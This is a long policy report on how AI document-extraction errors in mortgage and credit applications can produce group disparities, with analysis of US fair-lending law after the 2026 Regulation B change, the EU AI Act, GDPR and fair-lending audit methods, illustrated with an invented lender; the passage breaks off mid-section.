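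US mortgage applicants often drop out before a decision. Meehan and Park (2025), in *Racial Disparities in the Mortgage Application Process*, studied more than 37 million applications from 2018 to 2024. After adjusting for differences between applicants, loans, lenders and neighbourhoods, they found that Black borrowers were 41% more likely than White borrowers to have incomplete applications and 13% more likely to withdraw.

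Horowitz, Ky and Starling (2024), in *Lender-reported reasons for mortgage denials don’t explain racial disparities*, give unadjusted rates for conventional mortgages from 2018 to 2021:

| Applicants | Withdrew | Lender closed the file as incomplete |
|---|---|---|
| Asian | 15.2% | 2.7% |
| Black | 15.0% | 2.3% |
| Latino | 13.1% | 2.0% |
| White | 11.6% | 1.3% |

The article says withdrawals and closures are slightly more common among White applicants, but its figures show the opposite. Among denied applicants, Asian and Latino applicants were about 36% more likely than similar White applicants to have "unverifiable information" listed as a reason for denial. That reason could cover documents that software or staff couldn't read, but also large transfers the applicant hadn't explained.

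Neither study measured extraction errors or review queues, and people also withdraw because they find a better loan or lose the house. The data show only that applications often end before a decision and that this happens more often for some groups than others, so an audit should also measure time to decision.

### What happens to a blank field

A field can be blank because the document doesn't contain the information, the text is unreadable, the field has two possible values, or the field doesn't apply. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) recommends recording the reason. If the software records only a blank, the lender can't tell an applicant with no second job from one whose second pay stub was blurred.

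Some systems fill a blank field with a default value, such as zero. A zero for income leads to a refusal, while a zero for debt helps the applicant. Another option is imputation, which fills the blank with an estimate, such as the median income of past applicants. If the minimum income is $4,200, everyone with a blank income field passes when the median is $5,000 and fails when it is $4,000. If blanks are four times as common in group B as in group A, the share of applications decided using a guess is also four times as high.

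A language model may make such a guess even if nobody chose to impute values. Kumar notes that when he asked GPT-4o for a particular field, it tended to supply a plausible value even if the document had none. When he asked it to list what the document contained, it tended to miss inconspicuous items. His system makes both requests and treats disagreement between the answers as a warning.

The lender can also ask for the document again. If the software can't read the second upload either, the applicant may give up, or the lender may close the file.

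### US notices for incomplete applications

Regulation B sets rules for closing such files. According to *Comment for 1002.9*, part of the official commentary by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a lender has 30 days to notify the applicant of its decision once it has all the information it normally considers. If the lender can't decide without missing information that the applicant could provide, it can either deny the application as incomplete or send a notice of incompleteness. NAFCU, a credit-union trade association, explains that the lender must do one or the other within 30 days of receiving the application.

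The CFPB's *Sample Form C-6* (2022) is a notice of incompleteness that lists the missing information, gives a deadline, and warns that the lender will not consider the request further if the deadline passes. A lender can ask for the information by phone first, but if the applicant doesn't provide it, the lender must still send the written notice within the 30 days. If the documents arrive late, the lender can require a new application. An applicant who expressly withdraws gets no notice, but the lender must keep the records.

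Lenders can't deny an application as incomplete when they have enough information to decide. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* adds that lenders must make a diligent effort to collect missing information. BankersOnline's *ECOA/Reg B Requirements on Incomplete Apps* (2015) finds nothing in the regulation that exempts business credit from the rules on incomplete applications, so business applicants have some protection too.

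This guidance doesn't cover documents that the applicant sent but the software failed to read. If a person could read the pay stub, the lender arguably already has the information, so the 30 days may have started and "incomplete" may be the wrong reason. But an applicant asked for a pay stub she has already sent may not realise this.

### How many errors reviewers catch

A good reviewer can correct some of these errors, because someone checking an extracted income can look at the pay stub. A loan officer reviewing an uncertain prediction of default has no such check, since the outcome hasn't happened yet.

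Lonkar points out that a reviewer can also accept a wrong value or change a correct one, and recommends counting both. Let *p* be the chance that a value is wrong, *d* the share of wrong values the reviewer corrects, and *h* the share of correct values she spoils. After review, the error rate is

*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)*h*.

If *d* is 60% and *h* is 1%, review lowers a 5% error rate to about 3% but raises a 1% error rate to 1.4%.

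No one seems to have published a measurement of *d* for people checking extracted loan fields. The closest evidence concerns automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion without checking it. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey. The review covered aviation, medicine and the military, and found that people skip independent checks more often when they have a lot to do. A reviewer with a long queue is in that position, and $4,130 looks as reasonable as $4,310 unless she reads the pay stub.

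Highlighting the source of each value should make checking easier, but the highlighting can be wrong too. In tests by Harikrishnan and colleagues, the software found the right spot for 85% of fields on familiar documents. On unfamiliar forms, it did so for 70% of fields in the foreign-agent filings and 59% in the shareholder notices.

Using a second model as the reviewer may not help much. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model* (2025), researchers put deliberate errors into a table of data from published studies and had a language model check it. The model approved nine of ten wrong publication dates. It also missed entries swapped between two columns and rows swapped between studies, which together put wrong data in 40 cells, and it cited page numbers in support of the swapped entries. A current model would probably do better.

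The first example in this report, in which the software wrongly failed 12 of 600 qualified applicants in group A and 72 of 600 in group B, shows how much the reviewer's accuracy matters. Suppose the lender adds the review queue, half of each group's wrongly failed applicants land in it, and 10% of the people in the queue still give up. If reviewers never spoil a correct value, the number of qualified applicants who get loans is:

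| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 588 | 528 | 60 |
| Reviewers catch 20% of the errors | 587 | 526 | 61 |
| Reviewers catch 80% of the errors | 590 | 546 | 44 |

Good reviewers help group B considerably, even after the losses from delay, but poor ones leave both groups slightly worse off than no review. Even perfect reviewers couldn't help the 36 people in group B whose wrong values had high confidence scores. To find those errors, the lender has to check a sample of the files the software accepted. Jin and colleagues say financial institutions already have to do this.

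## United States lending law after the 2026 change to Regulation B

The invented lender wrongly refuses 72 qualified applicants in group B and 12 in group A without meaning to treat anyone differently. If group B were a racial group, its members could once have challenged this under Regulation B. The regulation implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), which bans discrimination in consumer and business credit, and it had recognised disparate impact since 1977. The CFPB reversed this position in a rule that it published on 22 April 2026 and that took effect on 21 July.

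CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) replaces the old text with a sentence stating that the act does not provide for the "effects test", the regulation's name for disparate impact. A neutral criterion now breaks the law only if it works as a proxy for a protected characteristic and the lender designed or applied it intending to help or harm people on that basis. A lender that deliberately set its software to reject Hispanic surnames would still be liable, but on the bureau's reading, one that simply bought inaccurate software would not.

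### The argument over the statute

ECOA forbids lenders to discriminate against an applicant "on the basis of" race, sex, national origin and other characteristics. The bureau argues that these words concern a lender's reasons, not the effects of its actions. It contrasts ECOA with the Fair Housing Act, which makes it illegal to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race. In *Inclusive Communities* (2015), the Supreme Court relied heavily on that phrase when it held that the housing law covers disparate impact. The old Regulation B supported disparate-impact claims only by citing ECOA's legislative history, including a 1976 Senate report stating that courts could consider the effects of a lender's practices. The bureau considers that history insufficient without similar wording in ECOA itself.

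The Fair Housing Act is the hardest point for the bureau. The act's section on home lending has no phrase about effects either, yet the Supreme Court held that it also covers disparate impact. The bureau replies that the same section exempts appraisers who consider factors other than race and the other protected characteristics, which would be pointless if the law banned only intentional discrimination. ECOA's exemptions differ because they permit things like asking about an applicant's age, which might otherwise count as disparate treatment. The distinction is reasonable, but the bureau acknowledges that Congress added the appraisers' exemption long after it wrote the section.

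The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an advocacy group, makes the opposing case in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026). It points out that the Supreme Court used the words "on the basis of" in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the employment case that established disparate impact, and that Congress had *Griggs* in mind when it expanded ECOA in 1976. Other opponents noted that ECOA ties punitive damages partly to how intentional a violation was, which seems to assume that some violations are unintentional. The bureau answers that the provision could refer to degrees of intent, and that even reckless disregard for the law is a form of intentional behaviour.

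Courts have not settled whether ECOA covers disparate impact. Two federal appeals courts have found that it does, though the Supreme Court vacated one of those decisions on other grounds. Two others assumed that it does without deciding the question. The bureau says that neither of the first two courts analysed the statute's wording.

The bureau also worries that disparate-impact liability pushes lenders to balance their decisions by race. This concern is weaker for misread documents, because a lender can fix the problem by reading everyone's documents correctly. The bureau is also concerned that liability would burden AI developers and could hold back models that expand access to credit. The pandemic lending study by Howell and colleagues supports the view that automation can expand access, but it doesn't show that the threat of liability would have prevented that expansion.

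Most of the roughly 64,500 comments on the proposal opposed it. The bureau expects the change to reduce lenders' legal exposure but said it lacked the data to estimate by how much (GAO, 2026).

### Two lawsuits and fewer federal enforcers

The National Fair Housing Alliance sued in federal court in Washington in May 2026 to have the rule struck down. According to NCLC, the alliance argues that the rule conflicts with the statute, that the bureau's cost-benefit analysis was inadequate, that the 32-day comment period was too short, and that the bureau's acting director had no authority to issue the rule. The alliance did not ask the court to suspend the rule while the case is pending.

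The National Urban League and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations filed a second suit in Massachusetts on 29 October (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). NCLC is among the plaintiffs' lawyers, so its account of the rule is an opponent's. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* describes the case as widening a continuing legal battle. Neither court appears to have ruled, and the rule remains in force.

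An applicant can still bring a disparate-impact claim under ECOA and ask the judge to reject the bureau's reading. Since *Loper Bright* (2024), courts decide for themselves what a statute means. *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes it as unclear whether courts will agree with the bureau. But ECOA protects lenders that follow an official rule in good faith, even if a court later finds the rule invalid. A lender could try to use this defence for refusals it makes now, whatever happens in the two lawsuits.

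Federal agencies are unlikely to bring such claims themselves. In August, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces ECOA against many nonbank lenders, stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims, according to Berry's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (2026). The law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, has removed disparate impact from its guidance and deferred its upcoming fair-lending examinations.

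### Home loans, other loans and state law

An applicant's options now depend largely on the type of loan:

| Loan | Disparate impact under ECOA | Disparate impact under the Fair Housing Act | State law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mortgage or home-equity credit line | Only if a court rejects the bureau's reading | Yes | Often |
| Car loan, credit card or personal loan | Only if a court rejects the bureau's reading | No | Varies |
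| Business credit line not secured by a home | Only if a court rejects the bureau's reading | No | Varies |

The Fair Housing Act covers loans to buy, improve or maintain a home, and loans secured by one. Figure Lending's home-equity credit lines would therefore be covered. The act bans discrimination based on race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, disability and family status, but not age or income from public assistance, which ECOA covers.

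In January 2026, the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) proposed to repeal its regulation on disparate impact. Repeal would remove HUD's explanation of how disparate-impact claims work, so courts would have to rely more on their own earlier decisions. It would not overturn *Inclusive Communities*, which interpreted the Fair Housing Act itself.

Private fair-housing groups, which help people bring many of these complaints, also have fewer resources. The National Fair Housing Alliance says in its *2026 Fair Housing Trends Report* (2026) that federal efforts to cut funding forced some groups to close temporarily and most to reduce their services. These groups and the Justice Department handled 20,805 housing complaints in 2025, down from 24,001 in 2024. The figures cover all kinds of housing discrimination but exclude complaints to HUD, which refused to share its data.

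For other loans, state law matters more. NCLC reports that every state except Mississippi has a credit discrimination statute, and it lists California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among those with strong laws. New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that credit decisions with a disparate impact may be illegal under state law. But the Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to strike down New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule, arguing that it forces lenders towards race-conscious choices (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*).

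Massachusetts has already used state law against a lender that automated its underwriting. In July 2025, Attorney General Andrea Joy Campbell announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student-loan company. Her office alleged that Earnest's underwriting model used the average loan default rate at an applicant's college, which put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage, and that the company failed to test its models for disparate impact. It also alleged that Earnest automatically refused some applicants because of their immigration status and gave some applicants inaccurate reasons for refusal. Earnest agreed to set up testing and oversight of its models.

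The case concerned how the model used correct information, not how software read documents, and a settlement doesn't bind courts in other cases. Still, a state that expects a lender to test its underwriting model could reasonably expect the lender to test the software that supplies the model's data.

Small-business owners have another disadvantage, because there is no national record of who applies for business loans and who gets them. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires lenders to collect this information, including the owners' race and sex. *Small Business Lending Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (CFPB, 2026) changed which lenders, loans and businesses the requirement covers and what data lenders must collect, and set a compliance date of 1 January 2028. These data could reveal a gap in approvals, but not whether misread bank statements caused it.

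### Proving a claim over misread bank statements

Suppose a home lender requires average monthly deposits of $10,000 and gets the same results as the invented lender. Applicants from group B, a racial group, sue under the Fair Housing Act. They have to identify a practice and show that it causes a disparity. The lender can then try to show that the practice serves a legitimate business need, and the applicants can respond that a less discriminatory alternative would serve that need as well. The old Regulation B described essentially the same test.

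The $10,000 minimum is the wrong thing to challenge, because 600 people in each group truly meet it. The applicants could instead challenge the lender's practice of deciding on extracted deposits without checking them against the statements. The lender uses the same software and procedure for everyone, so misread statements are harder to dismiss as isolated accidents.

To prove causation, the applicants need the original statements, because the lender's records show lower deposits for group B, which seem to explain the refusals. If the applicants find the wrongful refusals in those statements, they can trace the whole 6-point approval gap to the software. If fewer people in group B truly qualified, the applicants should claim only the part of the gap that errors caused.

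The 2026 rule did not change Regulation B's record-keeping requirements, which help preserve evidence. Lenders generally have to keep the information they used to evaluate a consumer application for 25 months after notifying the applicant of the decision, or 12 months for most business applications, after which the evidence may no longer exist.

The lender might argue that its software has trouble with certain banks' statements, not with certain races. That wouldn't defeat the claim if people in group B use those banks more often, but the applicants would have to prove that they do. They would also have to prove that the statistical gap is large enough, and the lender would surely point out that its adverse impact ratio is 0.90.

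**Business need.** Reading statements quickly and cheaply is a legitimate aim, and the lender could add that automation lets it serve people whose applications its staff would never have had time to read. It would have more trouble defending not checking the extracted data at all, because wrongly refusing qualified borrowers doesn't help it judge credit risk.

As an alternative, the lender could have software check the extracted deposits against each statement's balances. It could also have staff reread the statements of everyone it is about to refuse, which means 408 files in group A and 468 in group B. At ten minutes per file, this would take 146 hours. If the staff made no mistakes, they would find all 84 wrongful refusals, at about 1.7 hours each, and the lender would approve 604 people in each group.

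This last step is easier than in many disparate-impact cases. Replacing a credit score might make a lender's predictions worse, so the two sides can argue for years about how much accuracy would be lost. Reading a bank statement correctly makes the lender's own rule work better, so the remaining dispute would be about expense. A lender that makes very small loans might have a stronger case on that point than one that issues mortgages.

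Under ECOA, the same applicants could have perfect evidence on all of these points and still lose if the court accepts the bureau's reading.

### When the error comes from a vendor

A lender cannot defend against the basic disparate-impact claim by showing that it did not know the software was misreading documents. Even if another company built the software, the lender chose that vendor, decided which fields to trust and sent the refusal. ECOA covers "any aspect of a credit transaction", which presumably includes reading the applicant's documents.

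Regulation B limits a lender's responsibility for another creditor's violations if the lender had no reasonable notice of them. But it defines a creditor as someone who regularly takes part in credit decisions, and a company that only returns data fields probably doesn't. The limit would therefore be of little use to a lender that relies on such a company.

The lender has a better argument if the vendor changed the model without notice and the errors began the next day. It could say that it never adopted the faulty version as its practice, though that would become less convincing the longer it used the software without checking. A contract that makes the vendor pay for the lender's losses wouldn't change the lender's duty to applicants.

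Applicants might sue the vendor too. In *Louis v. SafeRent Solutions*, a federal court in Massachusetts let renters pursue a Fair Housing Act claim against a company that scored prospective tenants. A company that supplies only an income figure has less influence over the decision than one that supplies a score, so the case doesn't settle whether an extraction vendor would be liable.

### Rewritten names and disparate treatment

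ECOA still bans disparate treatment, so an applicant whose name the software rewrote might try to bring that kind of claim. In the lease experiment, GPT-4o misread less common handwritten surnames much more often than common first names. Suppose a larger test found such a difference when the handwriting was the same, and a lender refused applicants whose extracted names didn't match their identity cards. An applicant could say that she would have got the loan if her surname were Smith. Because surnames often indicate national origin, she could argue that the lender treated her worse on that basis.

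The lender would reply that the software responds to how common a name is, which is not a protected characteristic. The software also rewrote names such as Jame and Douglasson, which doesn't suggest hostility to a particular nationality. Under the new commentary, the applicant would also have to show that someone designed or applied the system intending to disadvantage people like her. Developers train models to produce likely text because this usually improves accuracy, and they can do so without anyone thinking about nationality.

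On these facts the lender probably has the better argument. The outcome is less certain if the lender has tested the software, found that it fails Vietnamese applicants five times as often as others, and kept using it. The applicant could quote the bureau's statement that reckless disregard for the law is a form of intentional behaviour. But the bureau was discussing punitive damages, and courts usually distinguish acting because of an effect from merely knowing about it. In the Georgia voter case, the judge accepted that officials knew about the racial disparity but still found no intentional discrimination.

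A lender takes a greater risk if it asks the software to judge origin. In the test by Toles and colleagues, language models were much more likely to flag a deposit as possibly foreign when the sender had a non-English name. If a lender used such flags to exclude income, it would be basing decisions on apparent national origin, even if it only wanted to find money from abroad. Although the names are the senders', Regulation B's commentary also bars discrimination based on the characteristics of people an applicant associates with. The lender could avoid the problem by looking for a foreign bank code or currency instead.

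### Accurate reasons based on inaccurate fields

The 2026 rule did not change the requirements for refusal notices. A lender's stated reasons must be specific and must accurately describe the factors it considered. When the software misreads a $4,310 pay stub as $4,130, the lender compares $4,130 with its $4,200 minimum and refuses the applicant for "insufficient income". That reason accurately describes the lender's decision but is false about the applicant, whose income was above the minimum.

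The lender could argue that the notice complies because income was the factor it considered. Regulation B's commentary says a lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. However, the 1976 Senate report said a statement of reasons gives people a chance to correct a lender that has acted on wrong information. An applicant who knows she earns enough may dispute the refusal, but one who earns close to the minimum may assume the lender calculates income differently.

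A loan applicant is better protected against an error in her credit report than against an error in what software extracts from her pay stub. The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires a lender that refuses someone because of a credit report to name the company that supplied it, and she can then get a free copy and dispute the error. She has no comparable right to see the extracted data unless the software vendor counts as a credit reporting company.

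The regulation, its official commentary and the bureau's sample forms are still in effect. In circulars published in 2022 and 2023, the bureau also told lenders that using a complex algorithm to refuse credit doesn't excuse vague reasons, and that ticking the nearest reason on a sample form isn't enough if it doesn't reflect the real one. A lender shouldn't rely on circulars alone, because the bureau can withdraw them at any time, and in May 2025 it withdrew 67 guidance documents at once. The duty to give specific and accurate reasons comes from the regulation and doesn't depend on the circulars.

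The regulation allows a lender to give more detail. The lender could tell the applicant that it read her monthly income as $4,130 from the pay stub she uploaded, that its minimum is $4,200, and that she can reply if the income figure is wrong. She could then find an error just by checking her pay stub.

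## Document extraction under the EU AI Act

US law mostly deals with misread documents after a refusal, when an applicant sues or a regulator investigates. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, puts duties on the companies that make and use "high-risk" AI systems before those systems affect anyone. Some systems that lenders use are high-risk. But the Act exempts minor tasks, and one of the lawmakers' examples describes document extraction almost exactly.

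### Which lending systems are high-risk

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses of AI, including evaluating individuals' creditworthiness or establishing their credit scores, except when the AI is used to detect financial fraud. Companies can still sell and use high-risk systems, but they have to meet requirements such as accuracy and human oversight.

The most detailed guide to the list is the *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which the European Commission, the EU's executive body, published on 19 May. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), the Commission took comments until 23 July and plans to adopt a final version by the end of the year. It does not appear to have done so yet.

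Under the draft, evaluating creditworthiness means assessing someone's ability and willingness to pay. This includes assessments for mortgages, ordinary loans and credit lines, but not for premium credit cards or holiday loans, because the Commission considers those inessential. It also excludes software that only sets a price.

Most lending to companies also falls outside the high-risk list. This includes systems that judge companies by their balance sheets, and company loans where the lender also assesses the owner who backs the loan. Sole traders are natural persons, but the Commission says that a system scoring the owner of an unincorporated business doesn't evaluate a natural person if it uses only business data. The Act probably does cover software that assesses a self-employed hairdresser from a bank statement that mixes customers' payments with birthday money, because some of that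 data is personal. It probably wouldn't cover the same software if she traded through a company.

The list also includes deciding who is eligible for essential public benefits, and assessing risk or setting prices for life and health insurance. It doesn't include handling insurance claims, so an insurer whose software misread a hospital bill could underpay a claim without breaking the high-risk rules.

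If a lender applies a fixed rule, such as a minimum income, the extraction layer may be the only part of the process the Act covers. The Act applies only to AI systems, which infer from their input how to produce an output, and a fixed rule doesn't do that. The extractor's vendor could argue that its product only reads documents and that the rule evaluates creditworthiness, but in its public-benefits examples the Commission treats software that translates or summarises an application as part of evaluating eligibility, and only then considers an exemption. This suggests that an extractor meant for loan applications would need the exemption too.

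### The exemption for narrow tasks

Article 6(3) exempts an Annex III system that poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". Mishcon de Reya's *Article 6 Classification Rules for High-Risk AI Systems* reproduces the article and the recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain a law's aims. The system must meet at least one of four conditions:

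- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of something a person has already finished.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, and doesn't replace or influence a person's assessment without proper human review.
- It performs a preparatory task for an assessment.

Recital 53 gives "an AI system that transforms unstructured data into structured data" as an example of a narrow procedural task. It describes the risks of such tasks as limited, even in a high-risk setting.

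Under the same recital, a system has no material influence if it doesn't affect the substance of a decision, and thereby its outcome, "whether human or automated". Software that turns a $4,310 wage into $4,130 can affect the outcome. The draft doesn't fully resolve this conflict, because the European Commission says both that meeting one condition is enough, with no separate risk assessment, and that companies must interpret the conditions narrowly and keep material influence in mind.

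The draft gives no example of an exempt system for credit. The closest examples come from other fields:

| What the system does | Commission's view | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Converts scanned visa files into text for indexing and sorts them into folders | Can be exempt | It doesn't rank, hide or judge documents |
| Organises information from CVs in a database that recruiters can search | Exempt | It has no material effect on who gets the job |
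| Answers a case handler's factual questions, such as an applicant's age | Exempt | The case handler must review the information |
| Summarises medical reports for a decision on benefits | Exempt | The case handler must review the relevant information in the reports |
| Translates applications for public assistance | Exempt | Translation is necessary but doesn't decide eligibility |
| Flags possible inaccuracies in benefit applications for investigation | High-risk | A flag can lead to delay or refusal |

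In the examples about factual questions and medical reports, the exemption depends partly on a person reviewing the information before deciding. Software whose output a benefits worker verifies, as Michigan describes for its OCR tool, would fit these examples well. The hypothetical lender applies its rule to unchecked deposits, so its vendor would have to rely instead on the examples about CVs and translation, which don't mention a check. But a bad translation can also decide a case, so the Commission seems to be assuming that the translation is right.

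The last example could matter for manual review queues, because a low confidence score can cause a similar delay even though it isn't an accusation against the applicant. However, the Commission would allow the exemption for a system that flags incomplete forms and sends them back to applicants.

### Profiling

An Annex III system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if its task is narrow. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their economic situation, reliability or behaviour. The Commission adds that profiling must involve some prediction, assessment or judgement.

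Copying a wage from a pay stub involves none of these, so it shouldn't count as profiling. Labelling a deposit as salary is probably also just sorting. But rating how stable a person's income is, or marking their spending as risky, is a judgement about that person. A vendor that added such a feature to its extractor could lose the exemption.

### Two ways to sell an extractor

The Commission treats AI components that jointly influence a decision as one system, so that companies can't avoid the rules by splitting up a product. A credit-scoring product that reads bank statements and then predicts whether applicants will repay is therefore high-risk as a whole, even if its extractor could have been exempt on its own. The same probably goes for a product that combines an extractor with a fixed minimum income and returns "approve" or "refuse", because it uses AI to evaluate applicants even though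 the income rule itself isn't AI.

Whether an extractor is high-risk is less clear when a company sells it as a standalone product to many lenders, and perhaps to landlords and accountants. Classification depends on the product's intended purpose, which the European Commission infers from instructions, contracts and sales material as well as technical documents. If the vendor presents the extractor as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as intended. Excluding credit decisions in the terms of service won't change the classification if the vendor's advertisements show the extractor being used on loan applications.

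Such a vendor can cite recital 53 and point out that its product is separate from any scoring system. But under the draft, a procedural tool linked to a high-risk system must also not "structure or feed outputs that materially influence" an individual case. An extracted income figure feeds such an output. Taken literally, this condition would deny the exemption to nearly every extractor connected to a credit-scoring model and exclude most of what the lawmakers' own example covers.

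The extractor's vendor may have a better case for exemption if the lender uses a fixed rule, because there may be no other AI system for the extractor to be linked to. Yet a wrong income figure is more likely to decide the outcome under a fixed rule than in a model that weighs dozens of inputs.

If a lender uses the extractor for credit decisions even though the vendor has clearly excluded that use, the lender too may take on the duties of a provider, the Act's term for the company that develops a system or puts it on the market under its own name.

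### Whether extractors should be exempt

The case for the exemption is that extraction, unlike a prediction of default, is easy to check against the document, and that clerks typed in the same fields for decades. The high-risk duties could be a heavy burden for a small vendor whose product reads loan files for one customer and restaurant invoices for another. Some lenders might respond by keeping older, less accurate software that doesn't meet the Act's definition of AI.

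But the option to check an extracted value protects an applicant only if someone uses it. When a rule is applied directly to the extracted income, one wrong digit can determine the outcome. The errors may also be spread unevenly, since tests have found that they vary by script.

I think the exemption makes sense only for lenders who compare the extracted fields with the documents before refusing an applicant.

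If a rule acts on unchecked fields, the extractor affects the outcome, and the exemption seems unavailable under recital 53's definition of material influence. A vendor could account for this in its instructions by requiring a check of the fields before any refusal. Under the draft, human involvement alone doesn't exempt a system, but it can help show that the system's task is narrow.

### Duties for a high-risk extractor

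The provider of a high-risk extractor would have to manage its risks, test it for biases likely to lead to discrimination, and design it to keep logs and allow human oversight. The extractor would also have to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, though the Act doesn't set a minimum level.

The instructions for lenders would have to state how accurate the software is, including, where appropriate, for particular groups of people. This could be the most useful duty for applicants, because vendors rarely publish field error rates by group. The phrase "where appropriate" leaves vendors some room to omit the figures for particular groups.

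The lender would have to follow the system's instructions for use, assign competent people to oversee it, and tell applicants that it is being used. Before first using the system to evaluate creditworthiness, the lender would have to assess its effects on fundamental rights. A refused applicant could ask the lender to explain the system's role in the decision.

None of these duties applies to an exempt extractor. But if its vendor supplies it as part of another company's high-risk product, the two companies must agree in writing on what information and technical access the vendor will provide. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, made breaches of this duty punishable by fines.

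Testing for bias may require data on ethnicity, which EU law restricts. The amendment lets companies use such data for any AI system, including an exempt one, when this is strictly necessary to find and correct certain serious biases. They also have to show that other data, including synthetic data, wouldn't work. A vendor can often test whether names affect accuracy by using documents for invented people, so it might need real ethnicity data only to measure how actual applicants fare. The amendment doesn't require companies to look for these biases in exempt systems.

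### The delay to December 2027

The amendment postponed the high-risk rules for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, partly because the technical standards were late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that standards bodies had by then published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management. Vendors therefore still lack an official standard for measuring accuracy.

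If a company puts a system on the market before the new date, the rules apply only once the company significantly changes the system's design. Until then, it can keep selling the same system to new customers. Replacing the language model inside an extractor might count as a significant change, but the amendment doesn't settle this. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

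A vendor that claims the exemption still has to document its reasons before selling the system, give them to national authorities on request, and register the system in an EU database. The amendment kept these duties but shortened the database entry. The vendor must still name the condition it relies on, but no longer has to summarise its reasons or list the countries where it sells the system. A lender could therefore learn from the database that its vendor claims the exemption, but not the vendor's reasoning. If the vendor decides that Annex III doesn't cover its product at all, it doesn't have to register it.

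Authorities can review how a vendor classified its system and order the vendor to comply. They can also fine a vendor that misclassified its system to avoid the rules.

### Accuracy under data-protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to extracted fields whether or not the software is high-risk. It requires personal data to be accurate, and companies must take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data without delay. If a lender's income field shows 4,130 when the pay stub shows 4,310, the field is inaccurate personal data. The lender is normally responsible for it, even if a vendor's software made the mistake. One error doesn't prove that the lender failed to take reasonable steps, but never comparing the fields with the documents would be hard to defend.

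Under the GDPR, applicants can also request a copy of their personal data, which should include the extracted income, and have errors corrected. Correcting the income figure doesn't automatically reverse a refusal, and the GDPR doesn't protect data about companies as such.

The GDPR also restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects, and it gives automatic loan refusal as an example. A lender may make such decisions only on certain grounds, such as the applicant's explicit consent. When it relies on the most common grounds, it must let the applicant contest the decision and have a person intervene.

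In its *SCHUFA* ruling of December 2023, the Court of Justice extended these limits to a company that didn't make the final decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a lender a credit score for a woman, and the lender then refused her a loan. The court held that producing the score was an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the agency could have avoided the rules by leaving the refusal to the lender, which might not know how the agency had calculated the score.

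An extraction vendor could face a similar argument, since a lender with a fixed rule relies heavily on the income field. But SCHUFA had predicted how someone would behave, while an extractor pulls information from a document the lender also has. A court would therefore probably see less need to extend the ruling to the vendor. The lender's automatic refusal, however, is already a decision under the GDPR. Having an employee approve each refusal without opening the pay stub probably wouldn't change that.

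In a 2025 case involving Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the same court held that people can ask how a company actually used their personal data to reach an automated result. A refused applicant could use this right to learn which income figure the lender compared with its minimum.

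## What existing fair-lending audits miss

US lenders and their regulators have several standard ways to look for discrimination. Most were designed to catch biased loan officers or credit models, and most rely on the lender's own records. If software makes mistakes when it fills in those records, auditors end up using the same wrong data.

### Approval ratios

The simplest check, the four-fifths rule, compares the adverse impact ratio with a warning line of 0.80. The auditor needs only each applicant's group and the decision, so a misread deposit doesn't distort the calculation. In the invented bank-statement example, group B's extra false denials lower the ratio only to 0.90. The software could wrongly deny 130 of group B's 600 qualified applicants, more than one in five, and the lender would still pass.

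The ratio also depends on the cutoff. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, had GPT-3.5 rate 801 applicants for teaching jobs from 1 to 5. When only a 5 counted as a pass, Black and Hispanic applicants passed more often than White ones. When a 4 was enough, White applicants passed more often, and when a 3 was enough, the groups passed at nearly equal rates. The estimates were imprecise, but an auditor could have reached any of three conclusions from the same ratings.

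A careful auditor would still notice the invented lender's 6-point approval gap. With 1,000 applicants in each group, a gap that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. But Coots, Bartlett and colleagues point out in *A Profit-Based Measure of Lending Discrimination* that a low approval rate may simply reflect differences in creditworthiness. Auditors usually use regression to check whether it does.

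### Regression on extracted data

Regression estimates how much a person's group affects the decision after accounting for other information, such as income. Suppose the auditor accounts for whether each applicant's extracted deposits meet the $10,000 minimum. The lender approved everyone whose extracted deposits met it and refused everyone else, so this one fact predicts every decision perfectly, and the auditor finds no group effect at all:

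| What the auditor accounts for | Group B's estimated disadvantage |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 points |
| Whether extracted deposits meet the minimum | 0 points |
| Whether true deposits meet it, among those who truly qualify | 10 points |

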